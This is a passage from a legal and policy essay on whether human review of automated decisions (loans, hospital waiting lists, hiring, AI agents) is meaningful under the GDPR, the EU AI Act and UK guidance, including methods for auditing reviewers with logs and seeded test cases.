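3. she is competent in the subject and knows when the output is likely to be wrong
4. she has relevant information that does not come from the system
5. she has enough time for the case, including more time for a difficult one
6. there is evidence that reviewers in her position catch wrong outputs and leave right ones alone

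The test includes the last condition because many reviewers in the experiments followed wrong outputs even though they were free to disagree. None of the laws compared here expressly requires such evidence, so on this point the test is stricter than any of them.

### The test applied to a hospital waiting list

Suppose the clinic with 200 patients on a ranked waiting list belongs to a public hospital in the EU, and its software calculates each patient's risk from the referral letter and health record.

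Under the AI Act, the ranking is probably high-risk. The Act's high-risk list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential services, including healthcare, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The European Commission counts software that ranks people for limited home-care hours as high-risk because it materially influences their access to care. Its examples do not include an ordinary hospital waiting list, but the same reasoning applies. The exemption for narrow tasks would not apply, because a system that scores patients' health profiles them. Software at a private clinic that treats no public patients would fall outside this category, but it might still be high-risk as a medical device.

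In the hospital's first arrangement, a consultant reads every referral letter before anyone uses the list. She can put a patient anywhere on it, and can phone the patient's general practitioner if a letter is unclear. Each letter takes her six minutes, so the original 200 take 20 hours, and the ten new referrals each week take another hour. She meets the first five conditions. To meet the sixth, the hospital needs evidence that she moves patients up when the score has wrongly placed them near the bottom. Even without that evidence, her involvement is probably meaningful under the GDPR as regulators now interpret it, so the ranking is not solely automated.

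The hospital could still breach the AI Act. Suppose the supplier never explained that the score is unreliable for patients with several chronic illnesses, and the hospital keeps no logs and has nobody monitoring whether the system's performance changes. The supplier would not have enabled the consultant to understand the system's limits, as Article 14 requires, and the hospital would have breached its own duties under Article 26. The consultant's careful reading may protect her patients from many errors, but it does not remedy either breach.

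In the second arrangement, the hospital uses the software's ranking immediately. Two specialists trained by the supplier monitor the system's performance and check 20 letters each week. They can move any patient or switch the system off. This could plausibly satisfy the oversight duties in the AI Act. But nobody considers most patients' places before the list takes effect, so the arrangement fails the first condition of the common test. Under the GDPR, the ranking is solely automated, so the hospital must meet the stricter conditions for health data.

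| | Consultant reads every letter, but nobody monitors the system | Specialists monitor the system, but nobody reads most letters in time |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR involvement condition | Probably met | Not met |
| AI Act oversight duties | Breached | Probably met |
| Common test | Met, if evidence shows that she catches errors | Not met |

So meeting the common test would probably take the hospital outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance with the AI Act. The AI Act results are still hypothetical. The GDPR applies now, but the hospital has until August 2030 to comply with the AI Act if this software is already in use and its design doesn't change significantly.

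### A shared core or separate tests

The laws share some vocabulary. Article 26 of the AI Act and Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive both refer to competence, training and authority, and EU data protection guidance refers to authority and competence. The 2026 regulation amending the AI Act warns against "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" of overlapping laws. It also lets a deployer refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment in its assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights, so the hospital does not have to describe the consultant's role twice.

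In medicine, another reason to connect the laws is Lazcoz Moratinos's argument that data protection and medical device rules cannot ensure human oversight throughout a system's life. He argues that the AI Act can link the rules on developing software to those on using it. For example, the supplier's disclosures about the score's weaknesses can help the consultant recognise a wrong ranking.

Lazcoz and de Hert would treat human intervention less as an individual right and more as part of the controller's accountability, meaning its duty to comply with the law and be able to prove it. Under that approach, several regulators could use the same evidence about the consultant.

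A common test could also make the law easier to follow. In its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates regulation. Regulators could share the core of a test and still vary the level of review. They could require a specialist to review a cancer referral but not a routine loan, and could set a higher standard for catching errors where a mistake might be fatal.

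The main objection to a single test is that the laws attach different consequences to human control. In data protection law, a finding that a human was meaningfully involved removes the special protections, so a lenient test deprives people of rights. Under the AI Act, adequate oversight is one of several duties, and meeting it doesn't release the hospital from the others. A regulator might reasonably accept weekly monitoring as proportionate to the system's risks. If the same monitoring counted as involvement under the GDPR, no one would review decisions about patients beforehand, and the patients would have no right under Article 22 to human review afterwards.

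A test focused on reviewers could also place too little responsibility on developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm, and thinks large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. If a score is wrong because of poor training data, correcting the model may protect more patients than asking a consultant to catch every error.

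These objections are convincing against a single pass mark, but less so against a shared body of evidence. Whether the consultant had time to read the letters and whether she would have noticed a wrong score are questions of fact, and the answers can be useful under every law. The requirement that she review each case before the list takes effect is harder to share, because data protection law depends on it and the AI Act usually does not. If regulators adopted a common test that ignored this difference, a hospital could present its weekly monitoring as proof that a human had considered every patient.

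## How human involvement can be audited

An organisation that claims its reviewers catch wrong outputs should be able to prove it. In 2024, 75% of UK financial firms reported using AI, according to the ICO's draft impact assessment. Of their AI applications, 55% involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous. Humans presumably play some part in the rest, but the percentages don't show whether they check outputs carefully or approve everything.

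An auditor at a bank that employs both the officer and the clerk can use several kinds of evidence. Written policies are the easiest to collect, but they are the weakest evidence because both employees work under the same ones. Seeded cases, which are test cases with a known wrong output placed among real cases, take the most work and are the best way to tell the two apart.

### Policies, training and authority

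The bank's written policy requires staff to consider every application individually and allows them to depart from the score. This shows that the bank gave the right instructions, but as Privacy Track puts it, such a document "proves intent, not practice". The bank could also have written it a week before the audit, so the auditor should check its date and ask some employees what they understand it to require.

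An auditor can learn more from a policy that denies staff authority than from one that grants it. If the policy requires staff to accept every score below a certain level, they have no authority over those applications, and the auditor needs no further evidence on that point.

Training records show who attended a course and what it covered, but not whether they learned anything, since people can click through an online course without reading it. In 2019, the ICO wanted training to give reviewers a healthy scepticism and a sense of how often the system could be wrong, according to Data Protection Report. The auditor can test this in ten minutes by asking each reviewer how often the score is wrong and for which applicants. Even real training may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan still followed faulty advice after 20 hours of instruction.

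To check whether reviewers have the authority to change a result, the auditor can log in to a test copy of the software with a reviewer's permissions and try to change one. She should also find employees who have overridden the score and see what happened in their next appraisals, because a bank can allow all its reviewers to override scores and still make it clear that they shouldn't.

### Logs of time and material opened

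The bank's software can record when a reviewer opened a file, which documents he opened and when he decided. If the log shows that the reviewer closed 300 files in 40 minutes, he spent an average of eight seconds on each. If he also never opened a bank statement, he almost certainly didn't review the applications.

Logs are much worse at proving that a review took place. A reviewer can open every document without reading any of them, or leave a file on the screen while doing something else. If the bank starts measuring review time, staff will learn to keep files open longer. The bank could also disable the "approve" button for the first two minutes, which would raise the average review time without anyone reading more.

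How review time varies between files is harder to fake than the average time. A reviewer who reads the files will usually spend longer on those with conflicting evidence, so similar times on simple and difficult files suggest that the reviewer is leaving them open without reading them. The auditor can also compare the log with records the reviewer doesn't control. If a reviewer claims to have telephoned 30 applicants, the phone system should show the calls.

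Logs also have an advantage over some stronger evidence because they cover individual cases. A rejected job applicant can't learn from a 90% error-catch rate whether anyone opened her application, but she can from a log. This matters most for people near the bottom of a ranking. Privacy Track points out that a tool can determine outcomes without issuing a rejection, by hiding low-ranked candidates from a recruiter's default view. A log might show that nobody scrolled past the first page, even if the employer's policy is for a recruiter to consider everyone.

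Auditors can calculate the override rate from the same logs, but that rate alone can't distinguish good review from bad. Detailed logs are personal data about the reviewers, so the bank needs a justification for collecting them and should collect no more than the audit requires.

### Reasons given

A written reason can show that the reviewer knew something about the case. "Insufficient affordability" is weak evidence of this because it would fit any refused application. "The score counts a loan that her March statement shows she repaid, but her rent takes 60% of her income" is much better evidence, because the reviewer could hardly have written it without opening the file, and the auditor can check both facts.

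The bank can fake this evidence by giving staff a menu of stock phrases, or by having a language model write a specific and plausible reason for each decision. That reason could include the rent and the March statement even if the officer had looked at neither. An auditor who suspects this can ask the officer to talk through some recent cases with only the raw documents in front of him. The officer may have forgotten many cases he reviewed properly, so the auditor should choose cases from the same day and not treat one failure to remember as proof that he skipped the review.

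An officer's recorded reasons can mislead even when they are honest, because an officer who sees a low score first may look for facts that support it. If the officer has to record a provisional decision before seeing the score, as Chanda's physicians did, the auditor can at least see when the score changed his mind. But an officer who knows the score is coming can enter anything as his provisional decision. This step also adds work, which the bank often bought the software to avoid.

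### Re-review by independent experts

None of this evidence shows whether the decisions were right. To find out, the auditor can give a random sample of finished cases to experts outside the bank. The experts should decide each case without seeing the score or the original decision, since either could bias them as it biased the reviewers. Ideally, two experts decide each case separately and a third settles any disagreements.

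The auditor can then compare the score, the reviewer's decision and the experts' answer to see whether the reviewer corrected wrong scores and left right ones alone. Re-review also lets the bank correct any mistakes the experts find in real people's cases.

The sample has to include cases where the reviewer agreed with the software. If the bank sends the experts only its overrides and appeals, they will not see the errors that everyone missed. A bank could also replace awkward files, so the auditor should draw the sample herself from the complete list of decisions.

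Experts can only judge the evidence they receive. If the file doesn't show that the applicant has repaid her debt, they may confirm a wrong refusal. A correct decision can also look like a mistake if the reviewer learned something by telephone and didn't write it down. The auditor should therefore let reviewers explain a disagreement before she counts it as an error.

The greatest difficulty is that errors may be rare. If a bank receives 20,000 applications a year and its software gets 0.5% of them wrong, there are only 100 wrong outputs a year. A random sample of 2,000 files would contain about ten of them. The auditor can sample more files from groups where errors are more likely, such as people who have recently moved to the country, and adjust the results for the uneven sampling. But she has to guess which groups those are, and she may be wrong.

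### Seeded cases

An auditor can create errors instead of searching for them. Airports have done this for more than two decades with a technique called threat image projection. While a security officer screens luggage, software occasionally adds a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's suitcase. If the officer flags the item, the software shows a message that it was artificial and removes it, and she then checks the original image. If she misses it, the software notifies her. The airport collects each officer's results over many shifts.

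The precedent shows that an organisation can test people during real work without harming the public. It also has known weaknesses. Officers can learn to recognise images the software reuses, and an added gun may look slightly unnatural. A loan file is harder to imitate than a suitcase, because the reviewer may need to compare several documents or call the applicant. Reasonable people can also disagree about some loans, whereas a gun in hand luggage is plainly a threat.

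At the bank, seeding could work as follows:

1. **Choose the errors.** The auditor lists mistakes that a competent reviewer could find, such as a repaid debt that the score still counts. She takes them from past complaints and expert re-reviews, so that they resemble the software's real errors.
2. **Build the cases.** She invents applicants, or adapts old files so thoroughly that nobody could identify the people in them. Each applicant needs a complete set of documents and a phone number that someone will answer in character.
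3. **Confirm the right answers.** Independent experts decide the cases without seeing the score. She drops any on which they can't agree.
4. **Add controls.** Some invented applicants get a correct output. Otherwise a reviewer who recognised an invented file would know that its score was wrong.
5. **Mix them into the queue.** The cases arrive at unpredictable times and look like all the others. Reviewers know that the bank uses seeded cases but not when or which.
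6. **Intercept the decision.** The software records what the reviewer did and stops the case before anything else happens.
7. **Score and explain.** A case counts as caught only if the reviewer reached the right result. The auditor records separately any case he referred to a colleague, and shows him afterwards what he missed.

No seeded result may reach a real patient or applicant. The auditor should put false scores only on invented files, because if a reviewer missed the error on a live application, a real person could be refused a loan. This rule is stricter than the airport method, which uses real suitcases but can restore the true image within seconds. Every invented file should carry a mark, hidden from the reviewer, that makes the bank's other systems block letters, payments and reports to credit agencies. The auditor should test the block before the first seeded case and account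 for every seeded case at the end of each day. If one is missing, she should stop the exercise until she finds it.

Hospitals need further precautions. An invented patient on a waiting list moves everyone below down one place, so the clinic has to remove invented patients and recalculate the ranking before it uses the list. Invented results must stay out of real medical records. An invented emergency could draw a doctor away from a real patient, so hospitals should test urgent decisions in a simulation, even though staff will then know that it is a test.

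A controller can manipulate a seeding test by choosing obvious errors, warning staff when cases are coming or assigning its best people that week. It can also dismiss the missed cases as unfair after seeing poor results. It is therefore better for the auditor to hold the list of seeded cases and fix the scoring rules beforehand. Reviewers may also be more careful because they know about the tests. Real applicants get the same extra care all year if the bank seeds cases all year, but if it does so only for one month before an inspection, the result is weak evidence of how well staff review cases in the other eleven.

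Even a good result covers only the kinds of error the auditor thought of. Reviewers who reliably notice repaid debts might still miss a model that scores self-employed people too low. The rate also doesn't show whether anyone reviewed a particular applicant's file, so the auditor still needs the logs.

### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose the bank's reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors. Their measured error-catch rate is 60%, but another 50 cases might have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. With the Wilson method, which suits small samples, the interval for 30 out of 50 runs from about 46% to 72%, so the reviewers may be missing anywhere from about 28% to 54% of these errors.

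To estimate how many cases would narrow this to five percentage points either way, the auditor can use a standard formula, in which *p* is the expected catch rate and *d* the margin she will accept:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² = 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 369

She needs about 370 seeded errors, plus the controls. Because the margin is squared, halving it takes about four times as many cases.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
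|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 370 | 222 | 55% to 65% |

These intervals assume that every seeded error has the same chance of being caught, independently of the others, but some reviewers catch more than others. If one officer caught all 25 of her seeded errors and another caught 5 of his 25, the average would again be 60%, but an applicant's protection would depend mostly on which officer reviewed her file. The auditor should therefore also report results for each reviewer, although those figures will be even less certain.

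A company that makes 300 hiring decisions a year can't sensibly add 370 invented candidates, but it could add ten. That would be enough to expose very bad review, though not to establish that a manager is very good. The confidence interval for his true catch rate would run up to only about 28% if he caught none of the ten, and would start at about 72% if he caught them all.

Small controllers, unlike large ones, can have an independent expert recheck every decision, which might take a week or two for 300 short files. They could also pool results with other companies that use the same software. That would show which errors reviewers tend to miss, but the pooled average could mask poor review at a company with a careless manager.

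Rare errors make the reviewers' detection rate hard to measure, even for large controllers. The bank with 20,000 applications and 100 wrong outputs a year could easily add 370 seeded errors, but its reviewers would then see nearly five times as many wrong outputs as before. They might become more alert, and the measured rate would then overstate the rate in a year without seeding. Adding only 100 would disturb their work less but leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Waiting for genuine errors is hardly practical, because experts would have to re-review about 74,000 applications to find 370.

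The problem gets worse if the auditor wants a separate rate for a small group, such as applicants with an unusual visa. She would need hundreds of seeded errors for that group alone, and reviewers would soon become suspicious of so many applications from it. For such groups, reading every real file may be more useful than estimating a rate.

### Who decides what rate is sufficient

A regulator can learn from the statistics that reviewers probably catch between 55% and 65% of a certain kind of error. It still has to judge whether that is enough, given what the errors do to people and what it is fair to ask of the controller.

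At a catch rate of 60%, the bank's reviewers miss 40 of its 100 wrong outputs each year. If two more minutes on every file raised the rate to 80%, reviewing would take about 670 more hours a year and spare 20 people a wrong decision, or roughly 33 hours for each of them. Some people would think this too much for a small loan that the applicant can get elsewhere, but few would if the software had missed cancers in those 20 people. More suspicious reviewers may also reverse more correct outputs, so someone has to decide how many people it is acceptable to harm in that way to protect others.

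Reviewers could also meet a single required rate while catching a smaller share of errors for some groups. They might catch 80% of errors overall but only 40% of those affecting disabled applicants. A larger sample would measure that gap more precisely, but it would not settle whether the law should accept it, which is a question about equality.

A regulator would also have to decide who bears the uncertainty. If the required rate were 65%, the bank's result of 30 out of 50 would be compatible with both meeting and missing it. The bank would fail if the regulator required the whole interval to lie above 65%, but would avoid a penalty if the regulator penalised only controllers whose whole interval lay below 65%. The stricter rule fits the GDPR better, since controllers have to be able to demonstrate compliance, but it would be harder for small controllers to meet. If the required rate were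 75%, a company with ten seeded cases would fail even if its manager caught them all, because the interval would still extend below 75%.

The Working Party's guidelines, the ICO's draft, the Spanish authority's criteria and California's regulations don't set a required catch rate. An auditor or software supplier would be wrong to treat its own preferred figure as the legal standard. A legislature or regulator could openly set a required rate, with different figures for different kinds of decision. Even without one, the measured rate is useful evidence, and a controller should find a very low rate hard to explain.

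### What regulators examine

In 2019 the ICO warned about reviewers who routinely agree with the system and called for regular risk monitoring reports that flag where this happens, according to Data Protection Report. Routine agreement is a good reason to investigate, but the flag would also catch a careful officer who agreed because the system's scores were all correct. Seeded cases would let her show that her agreement was genuine.

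The warning was part of the ICO's work on a framework for auditing AI. In November 2024 the ICO published the outcomes of audits of companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools, which had led to almost 300 recommendations. Audits of suppliers can improve the tools, but a supplier usually can't show how carefully a particular employer's managers read applications. The ICO's 2026 recruitment study looked at employers, but it wasn't an audit.

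The EU's data protection authorities may soon collect more evidence from employers. On 11 November 2026 their joint board, the EDPB, chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its sixth coordinated enforcement action, which will start during 2027. National authorities join voluntarily. The action will cover tools that screen candidates automatically and focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access to information.

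An authority could investigate the two rights together by comparing what an employer tells candidates who ask about a rejection with the employer's logs. If the employer tells a candidate that a recruiter considered her application, but nobody opened it, the authority has found a problem with both rights.

How much the authorities find will depend on their method. The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework* provides for an agreed methodology, but Privacy Track reported on 3 December that the one for 2027 had not yet emerged. It could be a questionnaire or an audit guide, and authorities may use the action for fact-finding or for formal investigations. A questionnaire would mostly collect policies and employers' descriptions of their own practice, which are the weakest evidence. Authorities would learn much more, with little extra effort, by asking each employer for the logs of, say, its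 50 lowest-ranked candidates.

Privacy Track advises employers to measure override rates, access to the underlying data and time per review before an authority asks. This is sensible preparation, but an employer could collect all three figures without learning whether its recruiters catch any errors.

### One person answering for many agents

These methods assume that a reviewer can consider each case. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision, make that harder. One employee might be responsible for 50 agents that each make 20 significant decisions a day. In a working day of seven and a half hours, she would have 27 seconds for each of the 1,000 decisions. If each decision took 30 steps, she would have less than a second per step.

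Heaton (2026) advises small businesses to have a human approve decisions about money, jobs or access to a service (*The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). This is a reasonable start, but at this volume that person would be approving decisions much as the clerk does. The ICO's position, as stated by its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, is that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

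The ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026 and accepted responses until 20 November. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the call sets out how the ICO currently reads the law on six themes, including automated decision-making. The call isn't binding, but the responses will inform the ICO's statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The ICO (2026) also plans separate guidance on agents in 2026/27.

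In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) counts 30 requests for evidence in the call. Five concern automated decisions, and the most specific is about how logging supports compliant decisions made in several stages. Under the security theme, the ICO asks about logs that record which agent took each action and that reveal tampering. Such logs would help an auditor establish where in a long chain an agent settled the outcome, and whether a human acted before or after that point. They wouldn't show that the human understood what she approved, so the auditor would still need separate evidence of that.

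The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* (January 2026) doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests that they may need to rely on supervisor agents. A supervisor agent could check all 1,000 decisions and send the 30 most doubtful to the employee, who would then have 15 minutes for each. Even if she reviewed those 30 very well, no human would have considered the other 970 people, so the decisions about them would be solely automated under the ICO's draft guidance. If the supervisor agent missed an error, the employee would never see the case.

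An auditor could seed errors here too, but she would have to test the whole chain. The ICO's January report warns that one agent can invent a plausible fact and pass it on through later stages of a decision. The auditor could plant such a fact at an early step and see whether the supervisor agent refers the case to the employee, and whether the employee then finds the mistake. She would need to run the test in a sealed copy of the system, because an agent acting by itself could make a payment or email the invented applicant's supposed employer before she blocked the final letter.

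A high catch rate for the whole chain would be good evidence that the organisation controls its agents, but it would not show human involvement in the 970 decisions the employee never saw.

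## Whether legal protection should depend on human involvement

When software alone refuses a loan, data protection law gives the applicant special protection. The applicant loses that protection if a competent officer takes part in the refusal. This is reasonable if officers usually correct the software's mistakes, but if they often don't, the applicant has lost her rights in exchange for a check that may not work. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against relying on human reviewers.

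### Green's argument

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He uses "oversight" broadly, so that it includes a person's involvement in individual decisions. Some of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others tell officials to keep their discretion, or call for "meaningful" human input. His argument runs roughly as follows:

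1. These policies let a government use an algorithm in serious decisions on condition that a person can check and correct its outputs.
2. The condition protects the public only if people are able to do that checking.
3. The evidence suggests that they mostly aren't.
4. The condition still reassures everyone, so governments adopt flawed algorithms that they would otherwise have had to justify or drop.
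5. When an algorithm then causes harm, the agency and its supplier can point to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green concludes that the policies create a false sense of security and should not be the main way to regulate government algorithms.

The experiments on doctors and recruiters mostly support Green's claim about people's abilities. The main exception is the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff had information that the software lacked. His claim is therefore more convincing for a clerk who has only the information the software had.

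The claim that human oversight makes bad algorithms acceptable is harder to show, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the oversight. The Austrian employment service's case is consistent with the claim, since a court approved its jobseeker model largely because advisers could correct the result, without figures on how often they did. But the service might have built the same model even if no law had mentioned human involvement.

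The argument also depends on what would replace the reviewers. If a bank's reviewers catch 60 of its software's 100 wrong outputs each year, abolishing review without replacing it would harm up to 60 more people a year. Green instead wants institutions to examine the algorithm before anyone uses it, so his argument counts against treating reviewers as the main protection but still leaves room for them.

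### Reviewers who take the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person in the position Green describes to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The person closest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

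One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft while flying it by hand. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although reliance on automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

The clerk who approves several hundred loan recommendations a day is in a similar position. If a newspaper finds that his bank has been refusing loans over debts that applicants had already repaid, the bank can truthfully say that an employee approved every refusal. The bank remains liable under the GDPR because it is the controller. But it can discipline the clerk, and a doctor who follows a system's wrong advice may face a negligence claim.

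Data protection law does little about this, since its conditions are meant to protect the person affected by the decision. The Spanish regulator is concerned about staff who suffer for disputing an output, and Elish argues that staff can also suffer for accepting one.

### What a reviewer adds besides catching errors

Green's critics can reject his premise that human involvement protects people only by correcting mistakes. A person who loses her benefits may reasonably want someone to hear her side, even if the answer stays the same. She may want a named official who has to defend the decision. Her circumstances may also be so unusual that no system has learned to handle them.

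The wish for a hearing is a good reason to involve people, but it does little to justify the current threshold, because an officer can meet that threshold without speaking to the applicant. If the aim is to give applicants a hearing, the law should guarantee one directly.

The case for an answerable official has a similar weakness. An official can answer for a decision only if she understood it and could have changed it. Otherwise the applicant gets a name but no real explanation, and the official becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system she had little control over.

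Unusual facts are the best reason to keep a human involved before the decision. A model might account for an applicant's past illness if it had her medical history, but the bank probably doesn't have that data and often shouldn't collect it. An officer can learn about the illness by calling her. This argument does not justify using reviewers who only confirm the model's output.

### What the threshold rewards

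The threshold also affects how organisations design their decisions. Suppose a UK bank receives 20,000 loan applications a year and refuses 8,000. If software decides alone, the bank owes refused applicants the statutory safeguards. If 5% of them ask for human intervention and each request takes half an hour, the bank spends 200 hours a year on these requests. The bank could instead have a clerk approve each output in eight seconds, or have an officer review each file for ten minutes.

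| How the bank decides | Staff hours if it offers safeguards only where it says software decides alone | Staff hours if every refused applicant has the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 200 | 200 |
| Clerk approves each output | 44 | 244 |
| Officer reviews each file | 3,333 | 3,533 |

Employing the clerk is the bank's cheapest option under the current rule, although he does nothing for applicants. The bank would be breaking the law, because the decisions are still solely automated, but it would save money until someone found out. If every refused applicant had the safeguards, the bank would have no reason to employ him.

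In this example, avoiding the safeguards saves the bank 200 hours, far less than the 3,333 hours that careful review would take. The UK threshold can therefore encourage token involvement but will rarely encourage meaningful involvement. In the EU, human involvement can determine whether the bank may use the software at all, so the threshold gives organisations a stronger reason both to review decisions properly and to pretend that they do.

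It is unknown how often organisations pretend that a system only supports human decisions. The ICO's draft impact assessment, which gave the figure of 1% of UK businesses using automated decision-making, doesn't estimate how many systems are wrongly labelled "decision support". The ICO's recruitment study is better evidence of mislabelling. The employers in it mostly seem to have been mistaken rather than dishonest. The incentive also helps to explain these mistakes, because an employer that benefits from the label has little reason to check how its managers treat the candidates at the bottom of the list.

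A clearer threshold would make such mistakes less likely. The ICO considered issuing detailed guidance on which stages of automation meaningfully involve a human, and carrying out a wider review of technical measures. It judged this option hard to deliver, partly because small organisations might struggle with the technical recommendations, and chose a less ambitious update.

### Three other designs

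A legislature could apply the safeguards whenever software materially helps an organisation make a significant decision about someone. The legal scholar Oliver Butler has worked on such "augmented" decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive already lets workers demand an explanation and a review of decisions that an automated system only supported. In the UK, central government departments must publish details, in a public register, of algorithmic tools with a "significant influence" on decisions that affect the public. The ICO reports that the register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, including tools for scoring the risk of benefit claims and for prioritising tax investigations. So a legal duty can depend on how much a tool influences a decision, although the UK register gives nobody a right to a review.

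"Material" influence could become as hard to establish as "meaningful" involvement. A bank might argue that its officer barely glanced at the score, and the applicant would again need evidence of what the officer was thinking. It would be simpler to apply the protections whenever the officer saw the score before deciding, which can be checked in the bank's logs. This would also cover decisions in which the officer ignored the score, but the bank would only have to explain those decisions and perhaps review them, not stop making them. Some exceptions would be necessary. For example, a doctor who sees a sepsis alert and treats the patient shouldn't have to offer a formal review of every prescription.

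Giving everyone the same safeguards would remove the small incentive the law now gives for careful review. A legislature could keep some of that incentive by requiring a second human review only if the first reviewer had not heard from the applicant.

Green's own proposal is a two-stage review before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. A benefits department, for example, would have to test a fraud score on its own claimants and show in a trial that its officials catch the score's errors. The UK duty to inquire could lead to similar tests, but a court applies it only after somebody sues.

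This would protect people who never complain, and it puts the burden on those who chose the system. But a test before use measures average performance, so it can't detect an error in one applicant's file, such as a repaid debt that is still listed. The algorithm may also get worse as the population changes. Green wrote about governments, and a bank couldn't realistically put its credit model to a public vote, though a financial regulator could examine it. If officials stopped questioning a system because it had passed, approval might create the same false security that Green attributes to human oversight.

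The third design is to let organisations automate more freely but give people strong rights to contest the result, which is roughly the course the UK has taken. It makes clear that software decides, and organisations don't have to employ people for nominal reviews. Its weakness is that people have to use their rights. Suppose the bank's software refuses 8,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are among the 400 who ask for a person to look again. If reviewers correct 90% of those 20 decisions, because the applicants bring new evidence, 18 people benefit. Officers who reviewed every file beforehand and caught 60% of the errors would help 60 people.

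The right to contest takes less staff time for each mistake it corrects, about 11 hours compared with 56 for review beforehand, but it leaves 82 people with a wrong refusal. For it to help as many people as review beforehand, two-thirds of those wrongly refused would have to complain, and the ICO acknowledges that people often don't know when an organisation has used automated decision-making or how it reached the result.

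The three designs deal with different failures, so a legislature could combine them. Proof before use would reduce errors nobody notices, and a right to be heard would bring out facts the system never had. Neither would depend on classifying the clerk's role correctly. The harder choice is whether to also require human review beforehand, because it takes so much staff time.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

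The EU is debating a limited version of the third design. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording for Article 22. That wording would replace the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a rule allowing such decisions only under the three existing exceptions.

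However, the Commission would widen the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. EU regulators have read "necessary" strictly, so a bank that could reasonably use loan officers may not be able to rely on this exception. Under the proposal, the exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", so the option of using officers would no longer count against the bank. An accompanying recital would have controllers choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, which leaves human review out of the comparison.

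Read literally, the new wording would cover almost every decision about a contract. A bank can't lend without deciding whether to lend, so that decision would always count as necessary, whether or not it needed to be automated. The Commission presented the change as a clarification that would give greater legal certainty, and business groups have supported it on similar grounds. They have a point, because controllers currently have to guess how much slower or more expensive human review must be before automation counts as necessary. But the proposal would end that uncertainty by removing most of the necessity test.

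AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. This slightly overstates the change to the text, which still allows these decisions "only" in three cases, but it is a fair prediction about contracts. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention, but whether it became a formality would depend on how many staff organisations kept to provide it.

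Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposal to past disputes. According to Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, they concluded that it would have strengthened Uber's position against the drivers whose accounts the company deactivated. Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though a person could have decided.

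This is plausible, but the change would not have affected the Amsterdam court's finding that three of the deactivations were solely automated. The change concerns whether Uber was allowed to make such decisions, which matters more for the fine it received in 2026. The Omnibus also would not allow Uber to automate suspensions in future, because the Platform Work Directive requires a human decision and has no exception for contracts.

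The study's concern about access to data may be more serious. The Commission also proposed to let controllers resist access requests that people make for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Uber drivers used access requests in this way. The proposal would make such evidence harder to get, but a law that permits more automation and relies on people to contest the results should make it easier.

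#### What the member states changed

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, at first resisted the change to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to have dropped the change. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), by contrast, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction as the Council retreated from simplifying the GDPR.

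In April 2026 the Presidency of the Council of the EU, the government chairing the talks, reintroduced a weaker form of an amendment. According to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise kept the prohibition, the individual's right and the existing exceptions. The clarification about contracts moved to recital 38, under which a decision should not have to be one that "could be taken only by solely automated processing" to count as necessary for a contract.

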